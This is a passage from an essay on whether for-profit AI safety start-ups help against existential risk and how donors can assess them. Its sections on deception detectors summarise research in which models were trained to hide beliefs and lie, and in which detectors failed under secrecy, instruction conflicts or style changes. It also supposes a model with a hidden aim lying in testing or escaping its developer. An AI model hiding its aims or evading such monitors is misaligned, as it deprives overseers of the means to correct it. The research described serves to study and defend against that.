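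Founders may also choose whatever work appeals to investors. AE accepts this danger in its essay and proposes to recruit investors who will wait years for a technical bet to pay off. But if a safety business needs patient investors who care about extinction, $190 billion is the wrong figure. Some of the right investors will be people like Eric Schmidt, who might otherwise have donated the money.

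Safety companies and nonprofits hire from the same pool of people. Mawby and Landes state that they assume new companies will add people to the field instead of taking them from nonprofits. But they also recommend shares as a way to attract talent, and shares attract nonprofit researchers too. Suppose a start-up hires 20 people, five of whom would otherwise have worked on existential safety. The field gains only if the 20 do, on average, more than a quarter as much for existential safety as each of those five would have done. A look-alike does nothing for existential safety, so it fails this test if it hires even one person who would otherwise have worked on it.

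There is some evidence that the field has more strong applicants than existing organisations hire. One young safety organisation guessed that those in a single hiring round could have staffed a handful of new organisations. Such a surplus would help a company that hires newcomers, but not one that needs experienced researchers. Attention is limited too, since ministers don't have more time when more companies want to talk to them about AI safety.

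### The 1:250 ratio

When critics objected to the essay online, one of its authors replied that "by some estimates" AI safety receives about $1 for every $250 spent on capabilities. The author argued that with so little safety work under way, finding approaches that might do a lot of good matters more than avoiding any that might do harm.

The 250-to-one ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending is not a measurement, and no published calculation seems to give exactly that figure. Dividing the $190 billion of venture capital by 250 gives $760 million. That is a plausible total for safety in 2025 if companies and governments added about $200 million to what philanthropists gave, but the match may be a coincidence. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts the ratio between 200 and 1,200 to one, depending on how one counts, and *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* uses 1,000.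 The ratio depends on whether capabilities spending includes data centres and whether safety spending includes the salaries that AI companies pay their own safety staff. It is probably at least hundreds to one.

The imbalance between safety and capabilities spending might favour start-ups. Suppose the world spends $1 billion on safety and $250 billion on capabilities, and a new company does $10 million worth of work on each. Safety work grows by 1 per cent and capabilities work by 0.004 per cent. Such a company could easily be worth having. But the example assumes that half of its work is existential safety. If the company is a look-alike, it adds nothing to existential safety, however large the imbalance. A boom in chatbot filters would also improve the ratio of safety to capabilities spending, as most people calculate it, without making extinction any less likely.

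The ratio also leaves open how much society ought to spend. The economist Charles Jones estimates that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP on reducing AI risk (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), which summarises his work, puts the lower end of his range at about $290 billion a year, more than all the venture capital that went into AI in 2025. If Jones is even roughly right, philanthropy cannot pay for what is needed. But protection from extinction benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so his estimate is a better argument for government spending than for start-ups.

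### What revenue measures

Mawby and Landes call revenue a "reality check". Sales show whether people want a product, so a founder with no customers learns that something is wrong. But a researcher can work for years on a theory that nobody will ever use, as long as grantmakers and colleagues find it convincing. In *Don't default to nonprofit*, Carol of Manifund adds that a nonprofit gets feedback from donors when it raises money, every 3 to 12 months, whereas a company may hear from its users within days or even seconds.

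Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, argues in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* that nonprofits distort a founder's incentives "slightly" and for-profits distort them "massively". Grantmakers may be wrong about how to improve the world, but they usually want to improve it, while customers want something that helps them now. Woods advises founders to try a nonprofit first, and to consider a business if the few funders who could afford their work turn them down.

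The advocates concede much of this. AE admits in a footnote to its essay that founders who rely on customers' opinions are grounded in their society's perception of reality, not in reality itself. Carol points out that companies get paid only for goods they can withhold from people who do not pay, and nobody can sell survival to one customer and withhold it from the neighbours. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston wants to make safety profitable, and he runs a fund that invests in companies trying to do so. But he thinks purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to solve existential threats from misaligned systems, and he also calls for public investment and international cooperation.

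Marius Hobbhahn makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. He runs Apollo Research, a safety organisation that was becoming a company when he wrote *The case for AGI safety products*. He supports a safety product only if improving it for customers also makes much more capable systems safer. This requires its methods to transfer from present models to ones that can complete research projects that would take an expert six months. He is less sure that they would transfer to anything more powerful.

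The customer's problem must also overlap with the one that makes AI dangerous. For instance, companies already pay for access controls that stop a dishonest employee from stealing data, and the same controls could restrict a misaligned AI. Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the product most likely to meet both conditions, though he said nobody had yet verified this in practice. He considers a business that doesn't meet both "actively bad", because sales will pull it towards less useful work. He would leave most theoretical research and most work on AI governance to nonprofits and governments.

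On this account, revenue can show that a monitor works and that people will use it, but the founder needs a separate argument that it will work on future systems. Hobbhahn accepts that the case for safety businesses should not convince people who think alignment requires a theoretical breakthrough.

### Products and laws

A research paper reduces risk only if someone reads it, believes it and builds what it describes. Buying a product is much easier, because the buyer can treat it as an ordinary spending decision. Mawby and Landes therefore expect products to spread safety methods much further than papers do, and they want companies to work at every stage between the AI developer and the user. They compare this to card payments, which pass through a shop's terminal, a payment processor and a card network on the way to the bank. Each can check for fraud, so leaving all the checking to banks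 would be foolish.

The comparison works well for criminals who misuse a chatbot and for agents that make mistakes in a customer's office. But a dangerous model might escape from its developer's computers before any customer had used it, and filters and monitors applied later could not catch it.

Mawby and Landes also cite companies that spread safety methods widely. Volvo gave away its patent for the three-point seatbelt, which has saved an estimated one million lives. WhatsApp took encryption that researchers had already developed and added it to an app with billions of users. Both examples show how much distribution matters, but both companies already had plenty of customers who came for something else. Volvo's belt also spread partly because competitors could copy it for free, and a start-up with nothing else to sell could hardly afford to give its product away.

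A start-up is more likely to keep its methods secret. Mawby and Landes reply that secret research is better than none, which is true if nobody would otherwise have done the work openly.

A commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who was also thinking of building safety monitors, worried that these might really be tools for making AI reliable enough to sell. The commenter suggested asking whether the capabilities team of a company with no interest in safety could have built the same thing. Someone from Apollo replied that monitors might well make commercial AI more useful but were unlikely to advance the most powerful models. The commenter answered that useful products make it more profitable to develop the next model. The commenter also hoped that monitors would give researchers realistic examples of misalignment, but noted that these might contain customers' private code.

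Mawby and Landes also believe that products can lead to regulation: "If companies can purchase safety, then governments can mandate safety." Legislators will find it easier to require audits if auditors exist, but governments sometimes require what nobody can yet buy. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 per cent before they had a practical way to do it, and catalytic converters followed.

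The law can also create a market for safety. According to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, companies invest in safety when lawsuits and investigations make it expensive not to. xAI restricted its Grok image generator after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised images of real people. Character.AI announced new safety features only after families sued over teenagers' deaths. In both cases, victims or relatives could complain. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, so governments would have to create this market beforehand, and they might be tempted to require whatever companies were already selling.

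### Founders as future donors

Successful founders can give their money to existential safety. Carol notes that the field is funded today because people like Dustin Moskovitz started companies. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* argues that altruistic people who become rich are a more promising source of money than people with inherited wealth who must be persuaded to give. AE's essay adds that start-ups would produce technically skilled investors who could later help evaluate grants, which the field badly needs.

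However, Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, which nobody funded as an AI safety project. Someone who wants to earn money and give it away can sell any harmless product, without using the field's name, donors or recruits. The money may also arrive too late. Mawby and Landes find it plausible that AI will transform society within a decade. A company founded today could easily take that long to make its founders rich, and it may never do so.

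Extra donations may also be less valuable by then. A Longview staff member, giving a personal view in reply to Carol, suggested that the near future could be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious nonprofit, because so much philanthropic money is coming. Carol doubted that money was the main obstacle and guessed that grantmakers were more worried about funding harmful or low-quality projects.

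### How companies and nonprofits drift

A critic of Mawby and Landes wrote that safety companies almost inevitably end up making things worse. The author who replied had often heard this claim but did not know of enough examples to call it a pattern. The author accepted that Anthropic was now accelerating AI, but said the company had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

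A commenter on *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* accused every company started by safety-conscious people of having done more harm than good, but later narrowed the claim to companies building general-purpose frontier models. Even if the narrower claim is true, it gives little reason to think that a company selling tests or filters does more harm than good.

OpenAI is the usual cautionary example. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings by 2024. Critics blame the subsidiary, but being a nonprofit also did not protect OpenAI's original aims. Other frontier developers have faced similar pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened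 important safety commitments. The institute's highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic.

The essay concedes, more fully than its author's reply to critics does, that many start-ups with a strong safety thesis will drift into capabilities work or faster-growing markets. Mawby and Landes think this is often a good thing, because the original idea may have been wrong. A founder writing for Andon Labs recalls that a first idea failed at Y Combinator, as many do there, and that three weeks later the team was working on a new one that brought in revenue. A founder can learn from the market that an idea was bad, but the market will reward the next idea for selling, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

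Hobbhahn describes how a company might sell safety tests to AI developers, who then offer it more money for tests of capabilities or environments for training new models. The founder can argue that the extra income will pay for more safety work. Hobbhahn worries about reasoning this way himself, because the argument is sometimes correct and it is hard to tell when.

Many AI companies, including Goodfire, are public benefit corporations, but Carol admits that the law does little to make their directors put the public first.

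Mawby and Landes make the serious counter-charge that nonprofits drift from their mission too. Researchers want papers at famous conferences, managers want bigger organisations, and everyone wants to please the grantmakers. If the work turns out to be useless, it usually goes unused and nobody notices.

| | Nonprofit | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it has to please | A few grantmakers | Customers and investors |
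| How often it gets feedback | Every 3 to 12 months | Within days, or even seconds |
| What brings in money | Work that funders believe will do good | Something buyers want for themselves |
| Where it tends to drift | Towards publications and funders' favourite ideas | Towards whatever is most profitable |
| What failure looks like | Unused research | Bankruptcy, or growth in the wrong direction |

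The charge has some support, since critics blame grantmakers for part of the field's rush into mechanistic interpretability. Fundraising can also waste a lot of time. Someone at Manifund complained of "funder chicken", in which each funder asks why another isn't paying while the applicant waits weeks or months.

A bankruptcy is more visible than an unread paper, but sales only show whether people want a product, not whether its method could prevent a catastrophe. Grantmakers are slow and sometimes wrong, but they can at least ask whether a project reduces existential risk, which customers have no reason to do. A nonprofit with an informed funder therefore seems the better choice for most existential safety work. A company has the advantage where Hobbhahn's two conditions hold, because it can improve its methods faster.

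### Whether most start-ups are too small to matter

Many defenders of safety start-ups think the danger is small. AE argues in an essay that far more researchers work on capabilities than on alignment, so anything a safety start-up accidentally added to capabilities would be negligible. AE also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 70 per cent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities. Another defender of safety founders thought it hard for a start-up to do significant harm unless it became a new frontier AI company.

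One commenter on *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* was even more positive about start-ups in general, and said that the harmful ones were usually trying to build very powerful AI or automate AI research. But the commenter thought that people worried about AI were unusually likely to start such companies, because they expect these technologies before most investors do and so have a business advantage there. The harmlessness of a typical start-up is therefore only weak evidence that start-ups founded by people from the safety field are harmless.

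Even a company that is tiny compared with the AI industry can take a lot of talent from existential safety. If Hazell is right that only 30 to 60 people seriously evaluate AI safety grants, a start-up that hired three of them would remove 5 to 10 per cent of these evaluators.

The argument from size also fits badly with the rest of the case for start-ups. AE expects most of them to fail and hopes that the few successes will be "hugely impactful". Suppose that 98 out of 100 safety start-ups achieve almost nothing, one grows into a company that makes powerful AI much safer, and one grows into a frontier developer that makes the race more dangerous. Nearly all of them would be harmless, but whether the hundred did more good than harm would depend on the two that grew.

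## How a funder can tell the difference

Guest and colleagues suggest that governments and foundations ask how much an alignment project would reduce the risk of accidents and misuse, how much it would increase that risk, and whether anything could prevent the increase. A donor considering a start-up also needs to know what the founders will do once customers and investors start to influence them. Six questions cover both:

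1. Which catastrophe would the project make less likely, and by what steps?
2. Would the method work on AI systems that are more capable than today's, or that are trying to deceive people?
3. Would customers pay for the work anyway?
4. Would the project speed up deployment?
5. What result would make the founders stop?
6. What binds the founders if profit and the mission part?

Suppose the software executive with $5 million to give receives two applications, each for $1 million. One company makes a filter that stops businesses' chatbots from giving false or offensive answers. The other is building a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is lying.

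### The catastrophe and the steps

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can avoid the filter on a bank's chatbot if the same model is available elsewhere without it. The filter's founder might say that filters will one day block such requests. That would be more convincing if the company planned to sell to the developers of the most powerful models, so the donor should ask whether any of those developers has shown interest.

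The detector's founder can describe how it would prevent a catastrophe. An AI system with a hidden aim lies about it during testing, the detector catches the lie, the developer trusts the result, and the developer fixes the model or holds it back. If each of the last three steps has an even chance of working, the tool would prevent one in eight catastrophes that begin this way, which would be a remarkable return on $1 million. The real chances may be far lower, but the donor can now ask about each step.

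*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that it is a mistake to demand a direct link like this, because accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes. Research can help indirectly by making safety features cheaper or by improving the attitudes of the people who build AI. That is reasonable, but the filter company could claim to do both.

A commenter on Scholl's post about safetywashing had learned to distrust indirect benefits. The commenter had left a well-paid job to become a policy trainee in the European Parliament, with only a strained account of how the work would lead to safe AI, and had met many people in AI policy who seemed to be making the same mistake. ThomasW, who worked for Hendrycks, replied that indirect effects are often very large. He gave the example of a billionaire funding AI safety research with a cryptocurrency fortune, presumably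 Sam Bankman-Fried a few months before FTX collapsed. A donor can accept indirect benefits, but she should ask for as much detail about each step as she would for direct ones. For example, she could ask which developer would adopt a safety feature if it were cheaper.

### Stronger and more deceptive systems

The filter was probably trained on attacks that people have already tried, and a more capable model might express harmful content in a form that wasn't in the training data. The founder could test for this by running the filter on the newest available model without retraining the filter. A filter that passed this test might still fail against a model that was trying to get past it.

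The detector's founder can point to a lot of research, but much of it is discouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four kinds of lie detector for Britain's AI Security Institute. When they instructed 31 freely available models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. They then trained 13 models to keep secrets, such as a belief about the user's sex, and checked in the models' written reasoning that they held the beliefs they denied. On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that did not read the reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, and guessing scores 0.5. The fourth detector, which read the reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the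 lie.

A detector may also be measuring something other than honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and told them to answer in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. A detector that measures obedience instead of honesty will rate the wrong answer as more honest. They ran two similar tests, one on answers that the context made more likely and one on the beliefs of a character the model was playing. All eight earlier detectors failed at least one of the three tests. A new detector that the researchers trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions passed all three.

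Other faults may be fixable too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that changes in writing style made detectors no better than chance on the largest model tested, but training them on more varied styles restored nearly perfect results. So a detector that fails today could be worth funding if the founders have a specific idea about why it fails.

Nobody can yet test whether a deception detector catches the kind of deception that matters most. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares three kinds of deceiver: a stick insect, whose body fools predators without any decision by the insect; a dog, which may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before; and a poker player, who bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. The most serious worries about AI concern systems that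 resemble the poker player, and the paper argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as that kind of deception. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so that its false answer is sincere.

The donor should also ask how often the detector raises false alarms. Apollo Research reported that its detector caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the detector's threshold, and after they corrected it the share of lies caught fell to 73 per cent. If a model gave 100,000 answers and ten were lies, the corrected detector would catch about seven of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

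A detector like that could still help investigators decide where to look. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" and consider it plausible. They think the "strong hope", that a detector could justify near-certainty that a model has no hidden goal, is well out of reach. A founder who promises the weak version may deserve a grant, but anyone who promises the strong one either doesn't know the research or is exaggerating.

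### Customers and deployment

Banks already pay for chatbot filters, so the donor's $1 million would mostly replace money from customers or investors. The founder might reply that she wants to add protection against biological weapons, which no bank would buy. The donor could offer to fund only that protection and find out how much it matters to her.

Few customers will pay to find lies they have never noticed, but others might build the detector without the donor's money. Cooney and colleagues work for a government, Smith and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, and both groups publish. The institute has also released its test models, data and trained detectors for anyone to use. The founder therefore needs to explain what the company would add to this free work.

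The filter would help banks launch chatbots sooner, though one supplier among many probably makes little difference. The detector's effect is harder to predict. A developer could use a clean result to justify releasing a model, even if the detector was hardly better than guessing. A detector that worked perfectly would carry a different danger, which Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem". Making an AI system do what its owner wants is harmful if the owner wants to misuse it. For example, a would-be dictator could use the detector to check that his AI was loyal.

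### Stopping and staying on course

The filter's founder would probably stop if customers stopped buying. That is a sensible reason for a business to stop, but it is unrelated to catastrophic risk. The donor could instead ask what the founder would do if newer models got round the filter but customers kept paying for it.

The founders could promise to stop if, after 18 months, their detector still scored below 0.7 on models that an outside team had trained to lie. They could still excuse a low score by saying that the models believed their own false statements, and they might be right. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other researchers had built to study lying or hidden behaviour, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The funder and the founders would therefore have to agree on the test models before the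 work started.

Neither company is likely to have a good answer to the last question. The filter company will build what its customers want, and the detector company may be tempted to switch to checking chatbots for factual mistakes, which is easier to sell. A promise to publish the detector's methods and failures would preserve some of the benefit, at least until new investors wanted to keep them secret.

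Given these answers, the donor should probably reject the filter and offer the detector company a small grant for an independent test before considering the full $1 million. A donor who expects the first dangerous systems to be much like today's might rate the filter more highly, but would still have to explain why its customers should not pay for it.

### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet to help researchers analyse how a paper affects existential risk. It has seven open-ended questions and eight tick boxes. Most ticks count against the work, but according to the instructions, no single answer is decisive.

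| Item | What it asks | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | How should the work reduce existential risk? | Authors have to state a case, and can say what would change their minds |
| 2. Direct effects | Which dangers, weaknesses or kinds of failure does it affect? | Basic risk analysis starts with the direct causes of failure |
| 3. Diffuse effects | Which indirect factors does it affect, such as safety culture or the cost of safety features? | Many accidents have indirect causes |
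| 4. What's at stake? | In what future scenario could it prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life? If none, how else could it be highly beneficial? | Work can be beneficial without being able to prevent a catastrophe |
| 5. Result fragility (box) | Does it rest on strong assumptions, lack tests on leading models or tasks, or depend on delicate settings? | Fragile results are less likely to influence how people build AI |
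| 6. Problem difficulty (box) | Is it implausible that any practical system could do the task much better than people? | Human-level AI may later make some research obsolete |
| 7. Human unreliability (box) | Does it depend heavily on hand-made rules, expert supervision or reliable people? | Hand-made methods tend to lose to general ones, and people make mistakes |
| 8. Competitive pressures (box) | Does it cost a lot of capability or economic value? | Companies may not adopt it unless regulators require it |
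| 9. Overview | How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | More capable systems can be safer or more dangerous |
| 10. Red teaming | How might it hasten capabilities or existential risk? | Authors have to argue against themselves |
| 11. General tasks (box) | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | It may contribute to capabilities |
| 12. General goals (box) | Does it help with general aims such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness? | As for item 11 |
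| 13. General aptitude (box) | Among people, does general intelligence or education predict the skill well? | The skill may just be part of general capability |
| 14. Safety via capabilities (box) | Does it improve safety by advancing other capabilities? | Safety researchers have plenty to do without this |
| 15. Other | What else needs clarifying? | Authors can explain doubts and awkward answers |

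Item 4 is the most useful for spotting look-alikes. An honest maker of chatbot filters would have trouble describing a large loss of life that the product could prevent, and would describe some other benefit instead. A tick at item 8 suggests that companies are less likely to adopt a method, but also that funding it would be additional, because they are unlikely to pay for something that makes their products worse. The sheet was meant for papers, so it has no items on customers, ownership or what would make the authors stop.

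The answers depend a lot on who fills in the form. One worked example covers a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool by training it on inputs designed to fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked item 8 because the method made models less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. Under item 10, they mentioned that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. They left items 11 and 12 blank because those improvements were limited and not part of the paper, but a less sympathetic reader might have ticked both.

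### Whether the forms help

Under Scholl's post, one critic compared the sheets to the safety questionnaires he had filled in as an experimental psychology student. Most people ran the study they had wanted to run anyway, he wrote, then adjusted their answers just before the deadline. He gave the example of a sheet attached to a paper on using AI to forecast events. The sheet's argument was that better forecasts would help political leaders through the turbulence AI might cause. The critic had spent about two years building a forecasting platform, and had given up because he thought the work did not matter for alignment. He believed researchers could write a similar justification for most AI papers. He expected the sheets, if they became common, to increase safetywashing, because researchers with nothing to say would be under pressure to claim a safety benefit.

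ThomasW agreed that people would exploit questionnaires, but thought they already exploited vagueness, blog posts and social influence much more. Without a sheet, funders could have been told privately that the forecasting paper was relevant to safety, and the critic would have had nothing in writing to attack. A sheet also prevents authors from changing their explanation to suit each audience. Authors whose work mainly advances capabilities have to admit it or make an argument that others can refute. ThomasW wanted sheets from people who claimed to work on AI safety or asked for safety funding, but did not want every conference to require them. He expected reviewers to challenge the answers.

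Answers on similar forms support the critic's prediction about what people write. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. When authors in the main track answered "no" and had to explain why, 44.9 per cent of the explanations were poor, often very short or empty. About 6 per cent of the checklists contradicted themselves, and 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. An earlier study of another checklist found that some authors gave the same answer to every question, and that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates.

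But these checklists were compulsory for everyone, which ThomasW wanted to avoid. Nobody seems to have tested whether grantmakers choose better when they question applicants about their X-Risk Sheets. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, but an applicant can now get a chatbot to write 15 fluent answers in a minute. A live conversation about one weak answer would be harder to fake. The form is therefore most useful to a funder who already knows enough to challenge the answers, and a newcomer would need an adviser.

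### Independent certification

Certifiers can check whether a company followed a stated procedure. For example, a good inspector might have noticed that Irregular's simulated cyberattacks had access to the real internet. Certification could also protect donors from exaggerated test results like Apollo's figure, although Apollo was not paying the researchers who corrected it.

A certifier that depends on fees has a reason to be lenient, and fair trade shows how companies can use competition between certifiers to weaken standards. Companies can also tune their products to a published test. To guard against this, an independent team can build new test models in secret and ask the company to identify the ones that lie without raising too many false alarms. But no certifier can honestly promise that a detector would catch a scheming superintelligence while researchers still lack examples of much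 simpler scheming. A general "AI safety" certificate would help projects that don't reduce existential risk, because donors would probably assume it covered extinction risk.

### Legal structures

The directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Goodfire, must by law balance profit against the public purpose in its charter. B Corp certification is a private label that the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that meet its standards on matters such as the treatment of workers and the environment. A filter company with generous parental leave and low emissions could do well by those standards, but a donor couldn't infer from this whether its filter reduced existential risk.

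Public benefit status is more relevant because it legally protects directors who turn down a profitable contract that conflicts with the mission. But a company can easily adopt it without changing anything, because the charter can name a purpose as broad as "beneficial AI" and directors have plenty of freedom in how they balance that purpose against profit. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance the two, so a donor who gave a grant and owns no shares cannot. Shareholders who sue generally need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares between them.

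Public benefit status did not stop Anthropic from weakening its promise to pause development. A donor who wants a firmer commitment could ask the company to give an outside charity a veto over any sale or change of mission. Investors may refuse, which would give her some evidence of how they expect a conflict between profit and the mission to end.

### Grant conditions and advisers

A funder can attach conditions to a grant, such as paying in stages, requiring the company to publish its failures, or asking for the money back if it abandons the research. Guest and colleagues want researchers to say whether a method will remain useful as AI systems become more capable, and a funder could require this in every progress report. Staged payments let a funder see early whether a team can do what it promised. But the founders usually know more than the funder, so they may propose milestones they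 are certain to reach.

Grant conditions have less effect as a company grows. If the detector company takes $1 million from the donor and later raises $40 million from investors, her money is about 2 per cent of the total. The company can spend her grant as agreed while the rest of its staff work on something different. Nobody seems to have compared grants with and without such conditions, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense.

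A newcomer cannot judge the answers to the six questions herself, so it helps to delegate the decision to an informed funder. In the earlier invented example, only 7.7 per cent of newcomers' money reached useful projects. At that rate, about $385,000 of the executive's $5 million would reach them. If an adviser took 5 per cent and directed only half of the rest to useful projects, those projects would receive almost $2.4 million.

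Applicants can exploit an adviser's friendships and theoretical preferences, and advisers who share a mistaken view will make the same mistake with every client's money. A donor can reduce this danger by consulting two advisers who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and asking each to explain a grant they regret. There is little evidence that delegation works, because informed funders mostly assess their own choices. The few dozen people able to give this advice are also already overworked.

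### Payment for results

Prizes and purchase commitments let a funder pay for an achievement without choosing a team in advance. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built craft that could reach space twice in two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered and together spent more than $100 million before one won in 2004. That same year, DARPA, an American military research agency, held a desert race for self-driving cars. No vehicle finished, but five finished the next race in 2005. But a later prize for landing a private spacecraft on the Moon expired without a winner.

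Purchase commitments work the same way but promise a market instead of a single reward. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would have been vaccinated anyway, since companies were already developing such vaccines for rich countries.

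A purchase commitment could help with AI safety products that customers neglect. Donors might promise to pay part of the price whenever an AI developer bought a detector that met an agreed standard. The standard would be hard to write, because AI safety has no equivalent of a finish line or a clinical trial. If donors had offered a prize for high scores on the usual tests of lying, a detector that picked up obedience instead might have won it. Competitors also have to pay for their own work until they win, which favours companies that already have investors.

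Rewards are safer for small results that other people can check. A funder could pay $50,000 to anyone who reproduces an important safety paper or finds a serious mistake in it. A referee with no stake in the outcome would judge the claims. Researchers could still waste her money by reproducing easy papers, so she or an adviser would need to choose the papers. She would be paying for results like the correction that lowered Apollo's figure from 96 to 73 per cent.
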